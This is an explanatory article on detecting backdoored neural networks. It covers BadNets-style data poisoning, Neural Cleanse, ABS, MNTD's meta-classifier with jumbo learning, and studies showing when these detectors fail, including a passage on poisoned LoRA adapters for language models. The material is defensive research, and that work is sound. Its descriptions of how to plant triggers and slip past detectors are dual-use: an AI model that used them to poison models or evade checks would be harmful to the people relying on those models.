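# MNTD and jumbo learning: detecting trojaned neural networks without assuming a known attack

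## Trojaned models, Neural Cleanse and ABS

A trojaned, or backdoored, neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but behaves wrongly, in a way its attacker chose, on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels or a faint overlay across a whole image. The risk arises whenever people use a network that someone else trained. Because training takes data, hardware and skill, many users hire a cloud service to do it or download a trained model from a public repository, and either source can supply a trojaned model.

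*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which trains a classifier to tell trojaned networks from benign ones by their outputs. MNTD aims to work without the defender knowing which attack to expect. Neural Cleanse and ABS, two other 2019 detectors that inspect a finished model, try to reconstruct the trigger, which requires them to assume something about the attack.

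### How a trojan gets in

The standard example of a trojaned model comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network that detects U.S. traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note. The network mislabelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. Networks trained with a picture of a bomb or a flower as the trigger mislabelled about 94%. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

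An attacker can plant a trojan by data poisoning. The attacker picks a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies a chosen label, and trains the network on the originals and the copies together. The network's architecture doesn't have to change, because the network learns the trigger as one more feature that predicts a label. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded even when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set. An attacker can also plant a trojan by retraining a finished model, without seeing the original training data.

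In a single-target attack, the model gives every triggered input one chosen label. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to another. For example, the model labels a triggered 0 as a 1, a triggered 1 as a 2, and a triggered 9 as a 0. Gu and colleagues built this all-to-all attack on the digits, and the network gave more than 99% of the triggered images the intended wrong label. Their stop-sign attack is narrower than the usual single-target definition because it targeted only stop signs, not every sign with a sticker.

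A buyer would naturally measure a model's accuracy on test images that the trainer never saw. Those images carry no trigger, so they test only the model's normal behaviour. The untrojaned sign detector scored 90.0% on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the one with the yellow-square trojan and 90.2% for the one with the flower trojan. On the digits, the network with the all-to-all trojan had a slightly lower error rate on clean images than the untrojaned one (0.48% against 0.50%). A larger set of clean images would not help, and nobody can test every possible trigger.

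Retraining does not reliably remove a trojan either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a trojaned U.S. traffic sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the trojan, retrained the same way, lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared.

### How to grade a detector

Most detectors give each model a score, with higher scores meaning "more likely trojaned". Researchers often grade detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a trojaned and a benign model, all except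 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random guessing has an expected AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 100%.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six scores would leave it at 89%, but a user who flags every model above 0.5 would then flag all six. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that computing AUC requires a set of models, while a user often has a single model to judge and needs a threshold. Neural Cleanse and ABS both include a threshold.

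### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the observation that a trojan creates a shortcut to its target label. Making a clean network classify every image as a speed-limit sign would require altering much of each image. If the network has a single-target trojan for that label, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends every image to the target label is therefore no larger than the trigger, and probably much smaller than the corresponding change for any other label.

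The method looks for that asymmetry. It needs access to the network's parameters and a set of correctly labelled clean images. For one label at a time, it searches by optimization for a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a colour pattern Δ. Together they turn an image *x* into a stamped image *x′*:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0 the pixel stays as it was. The search minimizes

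loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here *f* is the network, *y* is the label under examination, the loss is large when the network answers anything other than *y*, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which serves as the size of the change. The weight λ sets the price of a large mask. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the result still sends more than 99% of the images to *y*.

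Repeating the search for every label gives one mask size per label. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, this took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with early stopping.

What remains is to decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. With L standing for the list of mask sizes, the anomaly index is

index = |min(L) − median(L)| / (1.4826 × median(|L − median(L)|))

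The numerator is the distance from the smallest mask to the median mask. The denominator measures how far a typical mask lies from the median, and the constant 1.4826 scales that measure to match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Neural Cleanse flags the model if the index exceeds 2.

If five labels have mask sizes 16, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the median is 100, the distances from it are 84, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median distance is 10. The index for the label with size 16 is 84 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.7, so that label counts as the target of a trojan. In the main experiment of Wang and colleagues, all six trojaned models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had one below 2.

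With only two labels the test cannot work, whatever the model contains. Qiu and colleagues give the proof. Call the two mask sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. Their median is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Both sizes lie at the same distance from the midpoint, (b − a)/2, so the median distance is also (b − a)/2. The numerator and the median distance cancel:

index = [(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

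For a two-class model, the index is 0.67 whether the masks have sizes 99 and 100 or 1 and 1,000. It never reaches the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model as benign. (If the sizes are exactly equal, the formula divides zero by zero.) The problem is in the outlier test, not the search, because two values are too few to identify an outlier. With three labels, the index exceeds 2 only when the gap between the smallest and middle masks is more than about three times the gap between the middle and largest. Two-class tasks are common; sorting film reviews into positive and negative is one example.

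All-to-all attacks defeat the method for a different reason. Suppose a corner patch shifts every digit up by one. The patch sends different digits to different labels, so it is not a shortcut to any single label. For label 3, the patch works only on images of 2, so the search has to find a large change that also converts the other eight digits. The same is true for every other label. Xu and colleagues explain that every label suffers the same level of attack, so there is no anomaly to detect.

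Wang and colleagues anticipated triggers that work only on some classes, and they proposed running the search for each pair of source and target labels. For an all-to-all attack on ten digits, this should in principle find ten pairs, out of ninety, that need only a small trigger. They tested it only on a trojan for a single pair, where it succeeded. Searching every pair multiplies the computation by the number of labels, unless a more efficient search order reduces it.

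Neural Cleanse thus assumes a small trigger and, in its basic form, a target label that every triggered input receives. It still works with several such trojans in one model as long as most labels are clean. Wang and colleagues tested the limits of these conditions. On German traffic signs, a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image (about a fifth of the area) produced a mask as large as those of the clean labels, and the index fell below the threshold. On the same task, detection became very difficult once trojans targeted more than 8 of the 43 labels. The size limit varies by task, and in a model that recognized 1,283 faces, the method still caught triggers that covered 39% of the image.

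### ABS

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for the trojan inside the network. It is named after the practice of applying a current to nerve cells and observing the effect. The reasoning is that poisoned training makes the trigger a strong feature of the target label, and that some neuron probably comes to represent it. Forcing that neuron to the right activation should then produce the target label even without the trigger.

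ABS needs the model's parameters and as few as one clean image per label. It runs the network on an image, then varies one neuron's activation while holding the other neurons in its layer at their original values, and records the score of every output label. An exact calculation could grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples activation values, more densely where the output curves bend.

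Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that separates airplanes from cars. On an ordinary airplane image, a certain neuron has activation 20 and the score for "car" is 0.1. Raising the activation to about 70 makes the score peak sharply at 1.2, and the network classifies the image as a car. Changing the activation of a second neuron in the same layer produces no such peak.

A peak on one image is weak evidence of a trojan, because a trojan should work on any image of another label. For each neuron and each label, ABS therefore takes the smallest rise it observed across all the images of other labels. It then ranks the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest values. A neuron for a benign feature that two classes share will raise both labels, so its gap will be small. ABS treats the ten neurons with the largest gaps as suspects.

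For each suspect neuron, ABS reconstructs a trigger by searching for a mask and a pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does. However, ABS tries to increase the neuron's activation while keeping the mask small and changing the rest of the layer as little as possible. This usually fails with a benign neuron, since a change to the image that excites one ordinary feature disturbs others too. ABS uses 30% of the available clean images for the reconstruction and stamps the resulting trigger on the rest. The share of these stamped images that flip to the target label is the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR). According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code classifies a model as trojaned when this rate exceeds 88%.

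The threshold has to be that high because some benign models come close to it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues found benign networks in which a reconstructed "trigger" changed the classification of up to 80% of images to the target class. Two of these patterns made networks classify images as deer, and both looked like antlers. Most deer in the training photographs have antlers, and the networks relied on them so heavily that a pasted pair could outweigh everything else in the image.

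ABS makes different assumptions from Neural Cleanse. It allows a large trigger, even a photographic filter that changes every pixel, provided the filter is simple. But it assumes that each target label has only one trigger, that the trigger works on inputs of any class (which rules out all-to-all attacks), and that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced attack might violate the last assumption. They tested three training procedures that spread the trojan over many neurons. ABS still found the trojans, but it had to reconstruct triggers for 40 suspect neurons instead of 10.

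Qiu and colleagues got a much worse result from ABS with less effort. They trojaned networks by ordinary poisoning with a small patch, well within the stated assumptions. ABS caught the trojans when half of the training images carried the trigger but missed them when 11% did, although the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. They suggest that lighter poisoning leaves the trojan scattered over many neurons, which fits the result, but they did not test this directly. In a further experiment, they kept every weight of the trojaned network within 0.01 of its value in a clean one. In one such network, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time, and the REASR was 21.8%, compared with 21.2% for the clean network.

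These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues, who poisoned at rates of 1%, 9% and 50% and reported a REASR of 90% or more for nearly every model. The software may account for part of the difference. Liu warns in the readme of the released code that this version works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some network structures, and half of the Qiu group's tests used traffic signs. But the dataset restriction does not explain the failures on CIFAR-10, which suggest that the single-neuron condition holds for only some trojans.

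### The candidate trigger

Although both methods rely on assumptions, they give the user a candidate trigger and the label it leads to, whereas MNTD gives only a score. Neural Cleanse returns the mask and pattern for each suspicious label. The ABS code saves the masks, patterns and stamped images for every reconstruction that converts more than 80% of the test images. The user can then stamp the candidate trigger on new images and check whether the model predicts the corresponding label.

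The candidate trigger can also be used to repair a model. Wang and colleagues stamped it on a fifth of a small set of training images, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on that set for one pass. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's original trigger from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models.

However, a candidate can differ a lot from the attacker's trigger. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's square had a mask size of 3,481, while the pattern Neural Cleanse found had a mask size of 311 and was in another part of the image. When Wang and colleagues tried to repair this model by deleting the neurons that responded to the recovered pattern, that pattern's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time. A user who tested the repair with only the candidate would have thought the model was nearly safe. The search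 can also return a natural feature of the target class. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target. Depending on the random starting point, it recovered something like the rectangle in 60% of runs and what was probably a wing in the other 40%.

A candidate trigger is evidence for a person to examine. Liu and colleagues used ABS to scan 30 models of unknown origin from a public repository, 15 that estimate age and 15 that classify gender. For one age model, ABS found a pattern that made the model assign 88.1% of test images to the 25–32 age group, while no other age model scored above 57%. They judged the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The most suspicious gender model scored 86%, but two others reached 83% and 80%, so it is much harder to call an outlier.

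## MNTD's threat model and jumbo learning

MNTD detects trojans with a meta-classifier, a network trained to tell trojaned models from clean ones by their outputs, whereas Neural Cleanse and ABS search a suspect model for its trigger. To train the meta-classifier, the defender first trains thousands of small networks, called shadow models, and plants a different trojan in each model in one half. Each shadow model then serves as one training example in ordinary supervised learning, so detection depends heavily on which trojans the defender chooses to plant.

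### The attacker's powers and the defender's needs

Xu and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the training data and the model. The attacker can train a network from scratch on poisoned data, fine-tune a benign one, or retrain selected neurons, and can choose the trigger and the wrong behaviour. The only condition is that the trojaned model must be about as accurate as a benign one on validation data, since the user would otherwise reject it. They exclude hardware trojans.

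Some of the test models don't meet that condition. In one attack, the attacker starts from a finished network, computes a trigger that the network responds to strongly, and retrains a small part of the network. On handwritten digits, these models averaged 83.4% accuracy on clean images, compared with 98.5% for benign models. A user who checked the accuracy would have rejected them without any trojan detector.

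The defender has black-box access to the target model (the model under inspection). They can send it inputs and read the probability it gives each class, but they can't see its parameters or training data and don't know the attack. Later researchers have adopted much the same setting. In *DeBackdoor* (2025), the attacker may again use any method to plant the trojan, and ships the model as an executable file with a few clean samples. The defender must judge the model from its outputs.

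Among other things, MNTD still needs a small set of clean, labelled data for the same task to train the shadow models. This set can be smaller than the attacker's dataset and may overlap with it. In the experiments, the defender had a random 10% of the training data and the attacker had 50%. For the digits, that was 6,000 images for the defender and 30,000 for the attacker. For film reviews, the defender had only about 960 sentences.

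The defender also needs the full probabilities, because the top label alone carries much less information. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) measured the difference on a related problem by training a classifier to infer 12 attributes of a digit-recognition network, such as its activation function and training algorithm, from its outputs on 100 images. The classifier's average accuracy was 73.4% with full probabilities and 39.5% with only the top label, compared with 34.9% for chance.

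Under MNTD's threat model, the defender does not know the target's architecture. In the main experiments, however, Xu and colleagues gave the shadow models the same architecture as the target. They tested mismatched architectures separately.

MNTD also relaxes the black-box condition for text. It adjusts its test inputs by small continuous steps, which is impossible with words. Most language networks convert each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so MNTD adjusts those numbers and feeds them in directly. This requires access to the target's embedding layer, which a service that accepts only text would not provide.

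A defender who has all the weights can look for trojans without test inputs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) studies LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that people share to customize large language models. The researchers computed 20 statistics from each adapter's weights and trained a simple classifier on benign and poisoned adapters. It classified every test adapter correctly across three model families. Like MNTD, this detector learns from examples of trojans, but it needs the adapter's weights, so black-box access is not enough.

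Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, raise a more basic objection to assuming that the defender has benign reference models, since a defender who has one could simply use it for the task. But shadow models can be worse than the target because they learn from less data. On CIFAR-10, benign shadow models averaged 51.5% accuracy and benign target models 61.3%. The gap was much smaller on the digits, at 98.1% to 98.5%, and the shadow models did slightly better than the targets at telling homes from small businesses by their electricity use. MNTD is therefore most useful when the supplier has far more data or computing power than the user, a situation the experiments reproduce only in part.

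### Sampling the trojans

A defender who knew the exact attack could plant that trojan in the shadow models. Jumbo learning removes the need for this knowledge by planting trojans sampled at random from a wide range, called the jumbo distribution.

The sampling varies the trigger and the target label but always plants the trojan by data poisoning. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that attackers insert trojans in many ways but activate them similarly, by adding a pattern to the input. They treat two trojaned models as approximately equivalent if the same trigger causes the same wrong behaviour in both, however the attacker trained them. Poisoning can produce nearly any combination of trigger and wrong behaviour, so it can stand in for the other methods.

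This equivalence may not hold on the inputs MNTD uses to compare models, which usually won't contain the trigger because the defender doesn't know it. Two models can react identically to a trigger and still give different outputs on those inputs, and an attacker who knows the detector can exploit this.

To plant a trojan, the defender alters an input *x* as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

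As in Neural Cleanse, the mask *m* sets the trigger's shape and position and the pattern *t* holds its pixel values, but here each mask value is either 0 or 1. When the transparency α is 0, the pattern completely replaces the original pixels, and when α is close to 1, the pattern is barely visible. The defender also draws a target label and a poisoning rate *p*, the proportion of training examples to copy and alter.

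Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2, the pattern has brightness 0.9 at that point, and α is 0.6. Inside the mask, the new value is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48

Outside the mask, the pixel stays at 0.2. With α at 0.9, the pixel inside the mask would rise only to 0.27. The same formula produces a solid sticker when the mask is small and α is 0, and a faint overlay when the mask covers the whole image and α is high.

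For images, Xu and colleagues sampled from these ranges:

| Setting | Patch (80% of trojans) | Whole-image blend (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, at a random position | the full image |
| Transparency α | 0 in a quarter of cases, otherwise 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Target label | one random class | one random class |
| Poisoning rate *p* | 5% to 50% | 5% to 50% |

The largest patch covers about 3% of a digit image, and the next size up is the whole image, so no shadow model is trained on a trigger of intermediate size.

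The formula also works for other kinds of data. In speech, the trigger is a random signal lasting 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, and in electricity records it is a random pattern of use over one to five consecutive hours each week. For film reviews, the defender inserts one or two random words at a random place. Xu and colleagues excluded "yes" from these words because it was the trigger in their test attack.

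The complete procedure has five steps:

1. Train a set of benign shadow models on the clean data, starting each from different random parameters.
2. For each trojaned shadow model, draw a mask, pattern, transparency, target label and poisoning rate.
3. Poison the clean data with that trojan and train a network on the result.
4. Train the meta-classifier to separate the benign shadow models from the trojaned ones.
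5. Run the target model through the meta-classifier and read off its score.

A poisoning rate of 50% adds one altered copy for every two originals. The resulting trojans don't always work. In the CIFAR-10 shadow models, the trigger produced the target label 80.9% of the time on average, compared with 97.6% for the digit models.

### Meta-training and query tuning

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 benign and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each task, plus others for validation. A meta-classifier cannot take a network as input directly, so MNTD describes each network by its behaviour. It sends the same ten inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and joins the outputs into one vector:

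R = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x₁₀)]

For a task with ten classes, each of the ten queries returns ten numbers, so R contains 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a two-layer network, takes these numbers and returns a score for "trojaned". Training adjusts its parameters to bring the scores close to the labels, 1 for trojaned and 0 for benign.

The choice of queries matters because a trojaned model behaves normally on most inputs. Xu and colleagues found that random queries gave poor results that varied with the draw. They therefore adopted query tuning from Oh and colleagues, who had used it to infer the attributes of networks. The queries start as random noise, and training then adjusts them together with the meta-classifier:

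minimize, over θ and x₁, …, x₁₀, the sum over all shadow models *i* of L(META(Rᵢ; θ), bᵢ)

Here θ stands for the meta-classifier's parameters, bᵢ is the correct label of shadow model *i*, and L measures the error. Every Rᵢ depends on the queries, though they don't appear explicitly in the formula.

To tune a query, the defender calculates how the error would change if one of the query's pixels became slightly brighter. A brighter pixel changes the shadow model's output, which changes the meta-classifier's score, which changes the error. The calculation works backwards along this chain and needs the parameters of both networks, which the defender has from training them. The shadow models stay fixed while the defender tunes the queries and the meta-classifier.

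After training, the ten queries are fixed. The defender sends them to the target model and records the output probabilities, which requires no gradients from the target. Query tuning therefore works with black-box access, except for text.

Tuning the queries helped much more on some tasks than on others. It raised the AUC from 62.6% to 96.4% on film reviews, and from about 79% to 100% on electricity records for both attacks. On images, where random queries already scored above 95%, the largest gain was 3.5 points.

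A similar method from the same year suggests that tuning the inputs can matter for images too when the trojan is weaker. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) also tuned a set of inputs together with a classifier of the networks' outputs. For one test, they trained digit-recognition networks with only one poisoned image per hundred clean ones. Detection accuracy fell to almost 60% with random noise as input but stayed above 95% with tuned inputs. They used only small patches as triggers, a narrower range than MNTD's.

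### Training without trojaned examples

Xu and colleagues also tried a one-class version of MNTD, in which the defender doesn't have to choose any trojans. The defender trains only benign shadow models, and the meta-classifier learns what a benign model looks like and flags any model that is sufficiently different.

The method adapts the one-class support vector machine, a standard technique for detecting outliers. The meta-classifier gives every benign model a score, and training tries to keep those scores above a threshold *r* while pushing *r* as high as possible:

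minimize ½ · ‖θ‖ + (1/ν) · average of max(0, r − META(Rᵢ; θ)) − r

The first term discourages large parameters. The middle term penalizes each benign model that scores below the threshold *r*, and the last rewards a higher threshold. The constant ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many benign models may score below *r*. The defender tunes the queries here too, and treats a target model that scores below *r* as trojaned.

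The one-class version's results varied widely across the eleven tests. It reached an AUC of 100% for both attacks on electricity records, 99.9% for an all-to-all patch attack on digits, and between 64% and 83% on speech, film reviews and a CIFAR-10 patch attack. In the other four tests, all on images, it did no better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues suggest that trojaned and benign models produce similar outputs unless something triggers the trojan, so a detector trained only on benign models hasn't learned which small differences matter. This fits the failures but doesn't explain the perfect scores, and they left the pattern for future work. Trojaned examples are not always the most important factor, though. In the electricity results, tuned queries without any trojaned examples beat random queries with 2,048 of them by about 20 points.

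### The cost

Preparing MNTD takes about 14 hours for each task, and checking a model then takes 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needs no preparation but has to run a new search for every model. MNTD is therefore better suited to someone who screens many models for the same task, such as the operator of a public repository, than to a user with only one model to check.

Fourteen hours for 4,096 shadow models is about 12 seconds each, which is possible because the networks are small. In an experiment with larger photographs of cats and dogs, Xu and colleagues took about ten minutes to train each network. At that rate, training 4,096 shadow models one after another would take 28 days. They used 64 per architecture instead.

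On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues got good results for two attacks with only 16 benign and 16 trojaned shadow models, although accuracy kept improving as they added more. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) presents a rival detector trained with 20 shadow models and a single type of attack. The paper states that MNTD needs hundreds of shadow models because it has to learn from a variety of attacks.

### Which attacks the detector can recognize

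Xu and colleagues describe MNTD as making no assumption about the attack. This can mean that the threat model permits any attack, which is true by definition because they placed almost no limits on the attacker. It can also mean that a detector trained on one family of trojans will recognize the others, which is an empirical claim that the threat model cannot establish.

The family is much narrower than the threat model. The formula mixes each pixel with a fixed pattern, so it can't represent a trigger that slightly warps the image, since warping gives a pixel a value taken from its neighbours. *DeBackdoor* includes warping among the triggers an attacker might use. Other triggers, such as four separate pixels in the corners of an image, fit the formula but lie outside the sampled range because Xu and colleagues sampled only connected patterns.

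The range of goals is narrower still. Every trojaned shadow model in the image tasks sends all triggered inputs to a single label, which allows ten possible goals for ten classes. An attacker could instead choose a separate outcome for each class, either leaving it alone or sending it to one of the nine others. Ten options for each of ten classes give 10¹⁰ − 1, or almost ten billion, possible goals. Xiang and colleagues, including MNTD co-author Bo Li, argue that shadow models cannot effectively cover all these combinations.

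Detection may still work when the training set doesn't cover every attack. Image classifiers recognize photographs they have never seen, and trojaned networks may share some general trait that the meta-classifier can learn. But the tuned queries show that the detector adapts to its training examples. When Xu and colleagues trained it on the exact attack it would face, one query developed a pattern resembling the trigger, in the same corner of the image. With jumbo learning, the queries contained small local patterns instead, which Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute to the many small patches in the training set.

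The MNTD paper acknowledges that its formula does not cover every trojan, and says that a defender can extend the jumbo distribution to include new kinds. The defender must then train more shadow models and a new meta-classifier. Someone must also have described the new kind of trojan already, so for an attack that nobody has anticipated, the defender still depends on the meta-classifier's ability to generalize.

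## Detection of attacks and models absent from training

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on kinds of trojans and networks that the shadow models did not include, and it did well in nearly every test. But when two other groups ran it on networks with different training or architectures, it often did no better than guessing.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

The main comparison uses five datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. For each dataset, Xu and colleagues trained 256 benign target models, plus 256 trojaned ones for each attack. They used patch triggers on all five datasets and whole-image (or whole-signal) blends on all but the film reviews, which makes nine tests. The defender had only 2% of the training data in these tests, and the benign shadow models for CIFAR-10 averaged 39.3% accuracy.

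MNTD's AUC averaged 97% over the nine tests. Neural Cleanse can't handle the electricity records or the film reviews, which have only two classes. On the other six tests it averaged 80%, compared with 98% for MNTD. The gap was widest for patches on CIFAR-10, where MNTD scored 92% and Neural Cleanse 54%.

Neural Cleanse's score of 54% is odd because the method assumes this kind of attack, a small patch with one target label. CIFAR-10 is probably not the reason, since Neural Cleanse scored 84% against another attack on the same dataset. The target networks were only about 61% accurate, which may have obscured the differences between labels, but Xu and colleagues did not investigate this. They also used their own reimplementation of Neural Cleanse.

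These nine tests favour MNTD because the target models' trojan settings came from almost the same ranges as the shadow models', although no exact setting appeared in both. The paper neither tests nor cites ABS, so it provides no evidence on whether MNTD or ABS is better.

### Trojans outside the jumbo distribution

Xu and colleagues then tried triggers with new shapes: an apple, a heart, a diagonal, a corner pattern and a watermark. These change many more pixels than the largest patch in the shadow models. MNTD's AUC ranged from 97% to almost 100% on digits and from 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was also at least 93% on all five datasets against triggers made of separate pieces, such as one pixel in each corner of an image, or "yes" at the start of a film review and "oh" at the end.

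All-to-all attacks change the attacker's goal as well as the trigger. No shadow model had such a trojan, yet MNTD scored 99% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52% for Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues left out speech and film reviews because the attack rarely worked on those tasks.

The MNTD experiments also included two attacks that plant a trojan without poisoning the original training set. In one, the *parameter attack*, the attacker computes a trigger for a finished network and then retrains the network to respond to it. The attacker chooses only the trigger's shape and position. The retraining uses inputs reconstructed from the network, so the attacker doesn't need the original training data.

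In a *latent attack*, the attacker publishes a network whose trojan stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the network for a particular task. The attacker includes that task in the training, plants the trojan, and then removes the traces of the task from the network. Xu and colleagues ran MNTD after the user's fine-tuning, so their test doesn't show whether MNTD would detect the dormant trojan in the published network.

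The AUCs for MNTD and Neural Cleanse (NC), in percent, were:

| Attack | Digits, MNTD | Digits, NC | CIFAR-10, MNTD | CIFAR-10, NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.8 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 53.7 |
| Blend | >99.9 | 89.9 | 95.5 | 57.2 |
| All-to-all | >99.9 | 51.5 | 98.6 | 52.3 |
| Parameter | >99.9 | ≤50 | 98.9 | 53.1 |
| Latent | 99.1 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 83.8 |

On CIFAR-10, MNTD did better on all three attacks absent from its training than on the patch attacks it was trained to detect. Perhaps these three disturb a network more, since an all-to-all trojan affects every class and a parameter attack retrains the network on reconstructed inputs instead of real ones. If so, the high scores show that MNTD detects disturbed networks, which is useful but weaker than detecting any trojan.

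MNTD also worked when the shadow models were trained on different data. When Xu and colleagues used a different collection of digits, the AUC stayed around 99%. For CIFAR-10, they substituted ten classes from another photograph collection, such as rockets for airplanes and camels for horses. The AUC fell from 92% to 83% for patches and from 95% to 94% for blends.

MNTD was less accurate on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues used six standard image-network architectures to classify photographs of cats and dogs, trained the meta-classifier on five, and tested it on the sixth. Only the architecture was new, since the trojans came from the jumbo distribution. The AUC ranged from 81% to 90%. Each test used only 16 benign and 16 trojaned networks, so by a standard approximation the 81% has a margin of error of about ±15 points.

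### Longer training and deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues reran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD from the released code, using attacks that all three should be able to detect. For Neural Cleanse, they trained one clean and one trojaned network in each of four deep architectures, on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The method classified both networks correctly in only one of the eight pairs, which used the shallowest architecture. In five pairs it missed the trojaned network, and in the other two it flagged both networks. The reconstructed triggers looked more like the target class as the networks got deeper. Each setting had only one pair, so chance could explain some of the failures. ABS missed trojans planted with an 11% poisoning rate.

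Qiu and colleagues tested MNTD by varying how they trained the test models while leaving the meta-classifier unchanged. The original code trains the test models for four epochs, or passes through the data. When they trained the benign CIFAR-10 models for eight epochs and left the trojaned ones at four, the AUC for patch attacks fell from 96% to 50%. Cutting the trojaned models' training to one epoch lowered the AUC for blend attacks to 65%. Training the benign models on more data or in smaller batches had a similar effect. In each case, the meta-classifier gave higher scores to better-trained networks, whether or not they had a trojan.

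The way Xu and colleagues poison the data may have taught the meta-classifier to use extra training as a clue that a network is trojaned. Poisoning adds altered copies to the training set, so a trojaned network gets 5% to 50% more training steps than a benign one trained for the same number of epochs. Neither group tested whether the meta-classifier uses this clue.

The detector's score probably doesn't depend only on training length. The benign models trained for eight epochs had more training steps than any of the trojaned models. If only training length mattered, they should have scored higher, and the AUC should have fallen well below 50%. It stayed near 50%, which suggests that the trojan still raised the trojaned models' scores and the extra training raised the benign models' scores by a similar amount.

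Qiu and colleagues trained 20 benign and 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 networks for 50 epochs each, using the VGG11 architecture. The AUC was 43%, which is indistinguishable from guessing with so few models. When they trained the benign networks for 100 epochs instead, the AUC fell to 13%, so the detector rated the benign network as more suspicious than the trojaned one in 87% of pairs.

The VGG11 test changed both the architecture and the amount of training, so it can't show which caused the failure. The tests with unequal training are also close to a worst case, because every benign model had an advantage over every trojaned one. In a public repository, the amount of training would vary among both kinds of model, and the differences would partly cancel out. But a user rarely knows how long a supplier trained a network, and doubling a very short training run is a realistic change.

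### Choosing a threshold

A user judging a single model needs a cut-off score. The released MNTD code uses the median score of the test models, which requires a set of them. Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models, which a defender would have.

An invented example shows how this can fail:

| | Benign scores | Trojaned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | −8, −6, −5 | −3, −1, 0 |
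| Target models | 2, 5, 7 | 11, 14, 18 |

The median of the six shadow scores is −4, which separates the benign shadow models from the trojaned ones perfectly. Every trojaned target also scores higher than every benign target, so the AUC on the targets is 100%. But all six targets score above −4, so the user flags all of them as trojaned and is right about only three of the six. A threshold of 9 would give perfect results, but the user could find it only by scoring similar target models whose status was already known.

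The real results were similar. For one meta-classifier trained on digits, the shadow models gave a threshold of −4.69, while the test models had a median score of 15.70. Accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 52.5% across five meta-classifiers for each of two datasets, with patches and blends. Qiu and colleagues tried only this rule for setting the threshold from shadow models. A defender might do better by training some shadow models in the same way as the target, but would need to know how the supplier trained the target.

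### More tests on new architectures

In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of architecture more systematically. They trained MNTD on 256 benign and 256 trojaned networks in each of three architectures, then tested it on those three and three others. On German traffic signs with patch triggers, the AUC was 87% to 97% for the architectures in the training set and 52% to 57% for the others.

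These results are much worse than the 81% to 90% that Xu and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues trained on five architectures. When Yang and colleagues added a fourth training architecture, MobileNetV2, the AUC rose from 52% to 75% on the unseen ShuffleNetV2, but only from 52% to 56% on EfficientNetB0. The task also matters, as MNTD scored 69% to 83% on unseen architectures for blends on digits.

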